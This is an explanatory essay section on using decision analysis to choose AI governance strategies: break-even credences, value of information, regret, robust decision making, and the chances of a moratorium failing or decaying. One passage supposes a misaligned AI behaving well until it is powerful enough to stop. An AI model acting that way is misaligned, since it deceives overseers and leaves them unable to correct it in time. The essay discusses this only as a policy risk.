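The first figure is the break-even credence for these two plans, and the others are the break-even values for the remaining inputs. Reversal values are easier to argue about than a simulation because they don't depend on anyone's ranges. A critic of the slowdown can say which of the four conditions they believe, and a supporter can say what evidence would persuade them that it holds. The same calculation works for pairs of inputs. At a credence of 25%, the slowdown's loss must exceed only 8.3 points for regulation to rank higher, while at 60% it must exceed 37.5.

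### What more information would be worth

These checks show which uncertainties could change the choice, and an analyst can also calculate how much resolving them would help. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for health researchers, defines the expected value of perfect information as the expected benefit of choosing after learning all the uncertain facts, minus the expected benefit of choosing now. This difference is the most that any study of those facts could be worth.

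Take again the halt that gained 40 points if alignment was hard and lost 4 if it was easy. For someone above the break-even credence of 9%, perfect information is worth (1 − p) × 4 points, where p is the credence that alignment is hard. Someone below it would choose the alternative, and would gain 40 points by learning that alignment was hard, so for them the information is worth p × 40. The expected value of perfect information is always the smaller of the two:

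EVPI = min(p × 40, (1 − p) × 4)

Real studies are less reliable. The last column below shows the value of a study that is right 80% of the time, whether alignment is hard or easy.

| Credence that alignment is hard | Value of perfect information | Value of a study that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 points | nothing |
| 5% | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 9% | 3.6 points | 2.2 points |
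| 15% | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 30% | 2.8 points | nothing |
| 60% | 1.6 points | nothing |

Both kinds of information are most valuable when a person's credence is close to the break-even credence. At a credence of 30%, the 80% study has no value because neither answer would change the person's choice. If the study reported that alignment was easy, their credence would fall to just under 10%, which is still above the break-even credence, so they would still choose the halt. The same study could be very useful to a colleague whose credence was 10%.

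A funder can make a similar calculation for each input separately, to decide which one to study. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of anal cancer screening in women with cervical neoplasia*, for example, uses the method to ask how much better a screening decision would be if researchers knew one number exactly. As *Cost-effectiveness analysis of anal cancer screening in women with cervical neoplasia* explains, the information helps because uncertainty about one value can lead to the wrong yes-or-no decision. Applied to the simulated ranges for the slowdown and regulation, the method gives these values:

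| What the study would reveal exactly | Value |
|---|---|
| How much the slowdown gains if alignment is hard | 0.9 points |
| The right credence that alignment is hard | 0.6 points |
| How much regulation gains if alignment is hard | nothing |
| How much the slowdown loses if alignment is easy | nothing |
| All four | 1.7 points |

Learning the size of regulation's gain alone would not change the ranking, because the slowdown would have the higher expected value even if that gain were at the top of its range. Learning the size of the slowdown's loss alone would not change the ranking either. A funder who finds these ranges reasonable should fund research into whether a slowdown would work, perhaps by testing how much safety teams achieve with extra months, before paying for better forecasts of what a domestic law would do.

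Health economists often convert such values into money. One early evaluation of a melanoma treatment, *Early cost-effectiveness of tumor infiltrating lymphocytes (TIL) for second line treatment*, found the treatment cheaper and more effective than the alternative in 56% of simulation runs. It put the value of perfect information at almost €3 million, the most anyone should spend on further trials to settle the question. That figure covers only the uncertainties in the model. Models of AI governance could omit large uncertainties. The slowdown model, for example, has no input for whether the treaty collapses, so it assigns no value to studying how to prevent a collapse.

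To be useful, a result must also arrive in time and reach someone who would act on it. If a study is worth 2.2 points when a government follows its findings, but the chance of that is only 1 in 100, commissioning the study is worth about 0.02 points. Delaying the plan until the result arrives also makes the plan less effective if it works better when it starts early.

For people who are far from the break-even credence, it is usually more useful to study the other estimates. Someone with 60% credence that alignment is hard would abandon the halt only if its gain in the hard world were below about 2.7 points, rather than the estimated 40. Another survey about the difficulty of alignment probably won't change that person's choice, but evidence that secret projects would make a halt almost useless could.

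## Choosing a strategy when probabilities are disputed and plans can fail

Testing a ranking or calculating the value of more research still requires probabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity are too unreliable to guide policy.

### The case against ranking by number

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways of arriving at a probability. An insurer can estimate risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, but AI has never wiped out a civilisation, so there are no past cases to count. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory connects AI research to extinction. The third way is personal judgement, and they regard a number based on judgement alone as little more than a feeling.

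A forecaster can have a good record and still be badly wrong about the probability of a catastrophe, because common scoring rules barely penalize errors about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events that have a 0.01% chance. That estimate is a hundred times too high, but under the squared-error rule the error adds only about a hundredth as much to their average penalty as giving a fair coin a 60% chance of landing heads.

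Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts what its citizens build owes them reasons they could accept, and they do not think an unexplained 10% risk estimate is such a reason. They want policies that help whether the risk is high, negligible or somewhere in between. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they call their preferred approach resilience, which means preparing society in advance to limit harm and recover from it. Examples are incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger cyberdefences. They contrast this with keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which they think creates single points of failure.

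The usual reply is that a government that declines to state a probability still acts on one. For example, the halt gains 40 points if alignment is hard and loses 4 if it is easy. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the halt is acting as if the chance of hard alignment were below about 9%. Stating that probability at least lets other people dispute it.

This reply is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. The government's choice implies only which side of 9% it thinks the chance is on, and people can often agree about that when they can't agree on a number. Officials who put the chance at 20% and 80% would both support the halt. Officials who put it at 2% and 20% would disagree, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint would then matter a great deal, because no evidence could show which official was right. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reject the 40 and the 4, which have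 no better basis than the probability.

Resilience also depends partly on disputed probabilities. Incident reporting is useful in almost any future, so people can support it without estimating a probability. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition, including through openly released models, and they accept that some such measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government deciding whether to encourage open models has to judge how seriously to take that possibility.

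*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* similarly argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions. It recommends supplementing forecasts by evaluating each strategy across several plausible futures.

### A map of preferences

In a December 2024 analysis, Martin, Bullock and Katzke take a similar approach to comparing a moratorium with two alternatives. Their two variables are alignment difficulty and the time left before transformative AI, which they define as AI that can replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task.

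The alternatives are Cooperative Development, which relies on regulation and building defences early, and Strategic Advantage, the national race. Martin and colleagues connect Cooperative Development with Vitalik Buterin, Paul Christiano and Anthropic; Strategic Advantage with Leopold Aschenbrenner; and the moratorium with MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI.

They rate alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1–3, existing training methods are enough. At levels 4–7, researchers need methods that are still experimental, such as tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. At levels 8–10, alignment needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. The table summarizes their conclusions.

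| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years left | 5–20 years left | Over 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if only two or three years are left | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stricter oversight, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
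| Very hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

Cooperation works better when there is more time, because regulators need years to write good rules and society needs years to adopt new defences. When time is short, a central project can move faster and keep dangerous systems away from criminals. It can also cope better if alignment is moderately difficult, because it can do as much alignment research as its leaders choose without waiting for a regulator to require it. But a government that starts such a project decades early provokes an arms race without reaching its goal any sooner.

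If alignment is very hard, it makes no difference who wins the race, because the winner's AI will be misaligned too. Martin and colleagues call this a "suicide race". They still prefer cooperation when more than 20 years are left, because researchers may find a safer kind of AI in that time, and advocates who push for a moratorium too early may use up their political influence before they need it.

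For very short timelines, the map recommends a moratorium even if alignment is fairly easy. This recommendation is harder to accept, because a moratorium needs an international consensus and a system of inspections, and governments would have the least time to arrange them. Martin and colleagues see this difficulty and suggest agreeing on a moratorium in advance, to take effect when AI reaches some dangerous capability.

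In drawing the map, Martin and colleagues also assume that each strategy is feasible in principle, that China might negotiate in good faith, and that regulators can effectively require safety tests. They further assume that the reader is roughly indifferent between the strategies before considering difficulty and timing. They admit that this last assumption is unrealistic, and say that someone who expects Strategic Advantage to cause a world war should still disfavour it, though less so where alignment is easy and time is short.

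Martin and colleagues do rank the strategies by how easily advocates could persuade governments to adopt them, with cooperation first and a moratorium last, but that ranking does not affect the map. It may also be out of date. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Their request falls far short of a moratorium, but it would have been hard to imagine when Martin and colleagues wrote.

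### What the map leaves open

A person who is confident about both how difficult alignment is and when transformative AI will arrive can read a strategy off the map. A person who is unsure can still use the map if every cell they find plausible gives the same strategy. For example, someone who expects transformative AI in more than 20 years can support Cooperative Development without having a view on alignment. The map also shows which disagreements affect the choice of strategy. With ten years left, difficulty levels 2 and 3 lead to the same strategy, but level 8 leads to a different one.

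The map cannot help someone whose plausible cells favor different strategies, because it does not show how much better each strategy is. Suppose cooperation has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe if alignment is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. A moratorium with chances of 80% and 60% would produce the same map as one with chances of 60% and 35%, because in both cases cooperation is better if alignment is easy and the moratorium is better if it is hard. But anyone who puts the chance of hard alignment above 25% should prefer the first moratorium to cooperation, while the second is better than cooperation only above about 86%. Counting the cells in which each strategy is best would not help either, since the cells are not equally likely and a strategy could be best in many of them by a small margin.

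The two axes also include assumptions that are not in their labels. Martin and colleagues expect AI that arrives soon to improve quickly afterwards and to favour attackers over defenders. The left-hand column is therefore probably too unfavourable to cooperation for someone who expects AI soon but thinks it will mainly help defenders.

Their ranking of outcomes also omits magnitudes. It puts preventing extinction and futures dominated by suffering first, preventing authoritarian rule that people cannot reverse second, and keeping the future open to moral progress last. Most people would agree with this order, but applied strictly, it would favor a plan that lowered the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point and raised the risk of permanent dictatorship by 20 points. Martin and colleagues call their list a set of heuristics, so they presumably would not apply it that way, but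 then they need some idea of how much of one risk to accept for a given reduction in another.

### Choosing by regret

Decision-makers can use the sizes of plans' effects without assigning probabilities by comparing the plans' regrets. A plan's regret in a state of the world is how much worse it does than the best available plan for that state. A cautious decision-maker can choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The figures below are invented.

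| Strategy | Avoids catastrophe if alignment is easy | If hard | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 90% | 30% | 0 | 30 points | 30 points |
| Strategic advantage | 85% | 15% | 5 points | 45 points | 45 points |
| Moratorium | 80% | 60% | 10 points | 0 | 10 points |

The moratorium has the smallest maximum regret, at 10 points. Strategic advantage does worse than cooperation in both columns, so no credence about alignment could justify it here. (It might do better with less time left, which the table ignores.)

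Choosing between cooperation and the moratorium by regret gives the same answer as assuming that easy and hard alignment are equally likely, even though the regret rule takes no explicit probabilities. A person with only 10% credence in hard alignment would expect cooperation to avoid catastrophe 84% of the time and the moratorium 78%, yet the rule still picks the moratorium. Someone with good evidence that alignment is easy should not use a rule that ignores that evidence.

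The result also depends on which states the analyst includes. Suppose a critic adds a state in which the moratorium becomes a tyranny, where cooperation has a 90% chance of a good result and the moratorium has a 40% chance. The moratorium's largest regret rises to 50 points, so cooperation becomes the preferred strategy. This happens whether the chance of tyranny is 30% or one in a million. The analyst therefore still has to make a judgement about probability when deciding which states are likely enough to include.

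Adding a plan that nobody would choose can also reverse the order of the others. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe if alignment is easy and a 35% chance if it is hard, while a more cautious plan has chances of 70% and 50%. Their largest regrets are 15 and 20 points, so the first plan wins. If we add an extreme plan with chances of 40% and 60%, the first plan's largest regret rises to 25 points while the cautious plan's stays at 20, so the cautious plan wins. Advocates could exploit this by proposing an extreme plan that they don't want.

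### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a more thorough method called robust decision making. Planners have used it for problems such as securing a region's water supply over the coming decades without knowing how much rain will fall. The analyst starts with a proposed plan instead of a forecast and runs it through a computer model thousands of times, with a different combination of assumptions each time. The analyst then looks for what the runs in which the plan fails by some standard, such as a regret above 10 points, have in common. Planners can use this to revise the plan and test it again.

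*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using exploratory modeling for AI. It argues that trying to predict the few most likely scenarios is often futile in systems that change as fast as AI, and that policies should be able to do well almost regardless of what happens. It also recommends a related method, dynamic adaptive planning, for designing policies that people adjust as evidence comes in.

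Most applications to AI policy are simpler, using a handful of written scenarios instead of thousands of simulated ones. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five scenarios. The scenarios leave out any new policy by the British government, so that officials can add a policy to each one and ask what would change. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) also wrote five scenarios for decisions under deep uncertainty in *Advanced AI*, partly by listing the ways each factor could turn out and looking for combinations that make sense together.

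Five stories are easy to discuss in a meeting, but they cover few of the possibilities. Six uncertainties with three possible outcomes each produce 729 combinations. A policy that does well in all five stories could fail in a combination that nobody wrote up, and the computer search is meant to find such combinations.

The search needs a model, though, and AI governance has no good one. Water planners know roughly how a dry year affects a reservoir, but nobody knows how much doing ten times as much safety research would reduce the risk of takeover. Three very different curves fit the figures Lifland gives for his plans. An analyst could include all three, which is one of the method's advantages. But if every curve is wrong in the same way, running the model thousands of times will not reveal the mistake.

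### When a moratorium fails

All the figures for the moratorium so far apply only if it succeeds. Martin and colleagues warn that a failed moratorium may be much worse than no attempt. If it slows the most careful developers but not the reckless ones, the careful ones lose the lead they need to build defences, and a Western government that later wants to race will have lost its lead too.

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q, and a failed attempt leaves a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe if alignment is easy and 10% if it is hard. Attempting a moratorium then has these chances of avoiding catastrophe:

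if easy: 80q + 70(1 − q) = 70 + 10q

if hard: 60q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 50q

Cooperation's chances are 90% if alignment is easy and 30% if it is hard. The attempt never does as well as cooperation if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, it does better only when 10 + 50q is greater than 30, so q must be above 0.4. When q is below 0.4, cooperation is better in both states, so even someone who is certain that alignment is hard should not attempt the moratorium. When q is above 0.4, the credence in alignment being hard that is needed to justify the attempt falls as success becomes more likely.

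| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Credence in hard alignment above which the attempt is better |
|---|---|
| 40% or less | never better |
| 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 100% | 25% |

A ranking of strategies by effectiveness alone can reverse once feasibility is included. The two sides of the debate over a moratorium often consider different outcomes, with one describing what a moratorium would achieve if it worked and the other describing the effects of one that broke down.

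The threshold of 0.4 comes almost entirely from the harm a failed attempt does. If advocates campaign for a moratorium, governments refuse, and cooperation continues as before, the chance of a good outcome in the hard world stays at 30% instead of falling to 10%. Any chance of success then helps if alignment is hard. If failure lowers the chance of a good outcome to 20%, the threshold is 0.25. A treaty that governments sign and half of them break can therefore be worse than one they never sign, so advocates who cannot secure inspections may do better to keep negotiating.

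Cooperation can fail too, so discounting only the moratorium is unfair. Martin and colleagues note that cooperation requires many competing companies to keep to safety standards while the technology changes quickly, and they think a moratorium might be easier than people assume because it builds on existing chip export controls. Suppose cooperation works only 70% of the time, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the hard world is 10% when it fails. Cooperation's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe there falls to 24%, and the moratorium needs only a 28% chance of success to match it.

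Minimizing maximum regret is a poor way to choose between plans that can fail. Under the formulas above, which average over success and failure, the attempt has the smallest maximum regret when q is above two thirds. But someone who refuses to estimate q has to treat success and failure as separate states. The attempt's maximum regret is then 20 points, when it fails, and cooperation's is 30 points, when alignment is hard and a moratorium would have worked. The rule therefore selects the attempt even if it has almost no chance of succeeding, so even a rough estimate of q is better than none.

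### Plans that decay or turn into something worse

A plan can also fail after a good start. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* predicts that even a well-implemented shutdown would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. Lifland has guessed that an international slowdown or pause has a 35–40% chance of dissolving or weakening badly within five years. If the risk stayed the same every year, the chance would be about 60% within ten years, the length of the delay in the *AI 2040* story.

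There are few historical cases to check this against. Astral Codex Ten points to START and New START, the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia. Together they lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. These cases are consistent with almost any estimate for an AI treaty, which would also have far larger economic stakes. Larsen would like more serious research into how often such deals decline and what would make a decline less likely.

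Which deal is best also depends on how long it lasts, because researchers have better AI systems to work with under Plan A than under Plan S, the indefinite halt. Suppose the world starts with a 25% chance of avoiding takeover and, using invented rates, each year of Plan A adds 6 percentage points while each year of Plan S adds 3. Plan A can raise the chance only to 72%, because regulators may misjudge how far it is safe to go, but Plan S can raise it to 85%. The halt is then better only if it lasts more than about 16 years. If better AI doesn't help with alignment, as some critics of Plan A believe, both plans might add 6 points a year, and the halt would never be worse.

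*AI 2040* accepts much of this. It grants that the halt is simpler and therefore harder for inexpert regulators to botch, and says the choice depends on how long an agreement between the United States and China would last and how hard alignment is. This describes the disagreement more usefully than either side's overall estimate does, because historians can study how long treaties last without knowing anything about alignment.

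Governments can also make a collapse less harmful. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* recommends preparing to make computing power easier to control if the deal breaks down. A September 2026 summary of Plan A, which Hamamoto describes, proposes self-destruct switches on data centres. In the moratorium example, a measure that raised the hard world's chance after a failure from 10% to 20% would lower the required chance of success from 40% to 25%. Such a measure could help as much as a large improvement in the treaty's prospects, and engineers can start work on it before governments sign the treaty.

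Plan B, in which the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects and uses the extra lead to slow down and work on safety, has a different weakness. Its authors fear that politicians would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. This would combine the dangers of the race with more concentrated power and an earlier conflict with China. Sabotage appeals to people who want to beat China, but the slowdown frustrates them, so the slowdown, which is the useful part of the plan, has less support.

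Lifland gives Plan B a 50% chance of avoiding takeover and gives domestic regulation 45%. If the 50% applied only to Plan B carried out as intended, and a distorted version had a 20% chance (an illustrative figure), a one-in-six risk of distortion would lower Plan B's overall chance to 45% and erase its advantage. His figure already allows for some bad implementations, so this calculation may count some of that risk twice. But the advantage is small enough that anyone who wants to support Plan B should first explain what would stop a president from keeping only the sabotage.

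### Choosing a first step

A government can change its strategy later. Martin and colleagues think cooperation can turn into a moratorium fairly easily, because regulators can tighten the rules they already have. A government that has chosen Strategic Advantage can hardly turn back, since its rivals will have begun racing and will no longer trust it. A moratorium can give way to cooperation, but if chips have kept improving in the meantime, AI may advance very suddenly when the limits are lifted. Martin and colleagues doubt that a moratorium could turn into a race for advantage.

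Cooperation is more attractive if a government can switch strategies later. Suppose that, if alignment is hard, a cooperating government has a 50% chance of discovering this in time and switching to a successful moratorium. Cooperation's chance of avoiding catastrophe in the hard world then rises from 30% to 45%. As a result, the credence that alignment is hard needed to justify an immediate and certain moratorium rises from 25% to 40%.

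The 50% figure is the weak point because a government will switch in time only if something alarms it before AI becomes uncontrollable, and Martin and colleagues leave open how likely such warnings are. If misaligned AI behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to, the government may find out too late. Starting with the more flexible strategy therefore relies on trouble being visible early.

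*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly recommends that governments avoid overregulating now while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. That capacity is useful in nearly every future, but waiting is useful only if the need becomes clear before it is too late to act, so the two parts of the proposal should be judged separately.

Some measures keep options open without requiring that bet. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that AI companies publish information about how far they have automated their own research. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draw up guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement. Preparing inspections costs little if they are never needed, but a government that has not prepared them may be unable to offer a treaty when it wants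 one. These measures probably do little to reduce the risk by themselves, so people who support them still have to decide whether to slow down.

AI Futures Project has also changed its view of which step in Plan A should come first. In *AI 2040*, the treaty comes before serious domestic regulation. In August 2026, its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested starting with domestic regulation instead, the order that Kokotajlo preferred in his interview. The United States could begin regulating almost immediately, without waiting for China.

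The proposal starts with simple measures and moves towards ones that work better but are easier to get wrong. A minimum share of computing power for outside customers is easy to check, and a government could not easily use it to punish one company. But it provides most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, when that time is less valuable. A limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors, would slow companies when the danger was greatest and reward them for using safer methods. But it would depend on assessors who could resist pressure from the companies and a government that did not abuse the system.

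In an example from AI Futures Project, a full-speed race carries a 75% risk of takeover, and the risk limit lowers this to around 40%. The 40% figure is more optimistic than the 55% in Lifland's table for domestic regulation, probably because it assumes a well-run system. Suppose the simpler rule would give a 50% risk and a badly run risk limit would give 70% (both figures are invented). The risk limit is then the better choice only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being run well. A government that has never regulated AI companies might therefore reasonably start with the simpler rule and use it to find out how good its regulators are.

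The United States could also tighten the risk limit if China introduced similar rules and relax it if China sped up its AI development. This would give China a reason to regulate, but it would give American companies a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, so the US government would need its own information on that progress.

### Writing out how a plan succeeds

*AI 2040* tests a proposal by trying to tell a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal improves the world. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* claims that many proposals fail this test and that others improve because it exposes their weak points. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh likewise finds that some near-term proposals look great at first but fail once he traces their effects.

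The test works because a story leaves less room for vagueness. An abstract proposal can simply say "verify compliance", but *AI 2040* has to describe what inspectors would do in the first year. Companies declare their chip purchases, and about 1% of sales turn out to be untraceable. Satellite images help locate half of the missing chips, and both governments offer money and legal amnesty for the rest. *AI 2040* also puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could move to seize them if the deal collapsed. It expects the owner to destroy its own chips to keep them out of the rival's hands. This detail lets a critic ask whether Beijing would ever accept such an arrangement.

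Anyone can apply the test to a smaller proposal, such as a licensing law. They would have to decide who grants licences, what happens when the leading company threatens to move abroad, and how an inspector recognises a dangerous training run. If they cannot write the next paragraph without a convenient coincidence, the proposal probably has a gap there.

Writers can still hide a gap in a plan by choosing how people behave. *AI 2040* makes such a choice openly, making America wise "by narrative fiat", as Astral Codex Ten puts it. This is a sensible way to study whether China would accept a good offer, but it doesn't test whether an American president would make the offer or whether the next president would honour it. A second story with the same treaty and an ordinary, distracted American government would be a harder test of the plan.

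A detailed story can also persuade more than it should, because each added detail makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the previous one, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. The plan may be more likely to succeed than that, because it could also succeed in ways that nobody wrote down. For each step, it is more useful to ask what people would do if it went wrong. *Plan A by AI 2040* says its scenario probably makes the future more understandable to humans than it will really be. If so, some of the worst failures may be ones that no author would think to include.

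Larsen names several rival plans that still need scenarios, including limits on each country's stock of AI chips, a single international project modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, and a version of Plan A that begins with domestic regulation. He would also welcome scenarios for plans that are worse than Plan A but easier to carry out. One of these could be the better choice, given how much the chance of success matters in the moratorium example.

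A convincing story about how a moratorium might succeed is not enough to establish whether attempts would succeed 30% or 50% of the time, which matters because the threshold is 40%. Researchers could get a rough estimate by having many teams of former officials play the same negotiation and counting how often they reached a deal that lasted. The count would be a poor forecast because the players would not face elections or real enemies. But the games could still show which clause most often caused deals to fail, and negotiators could fix that clause without knowing the exact odds.
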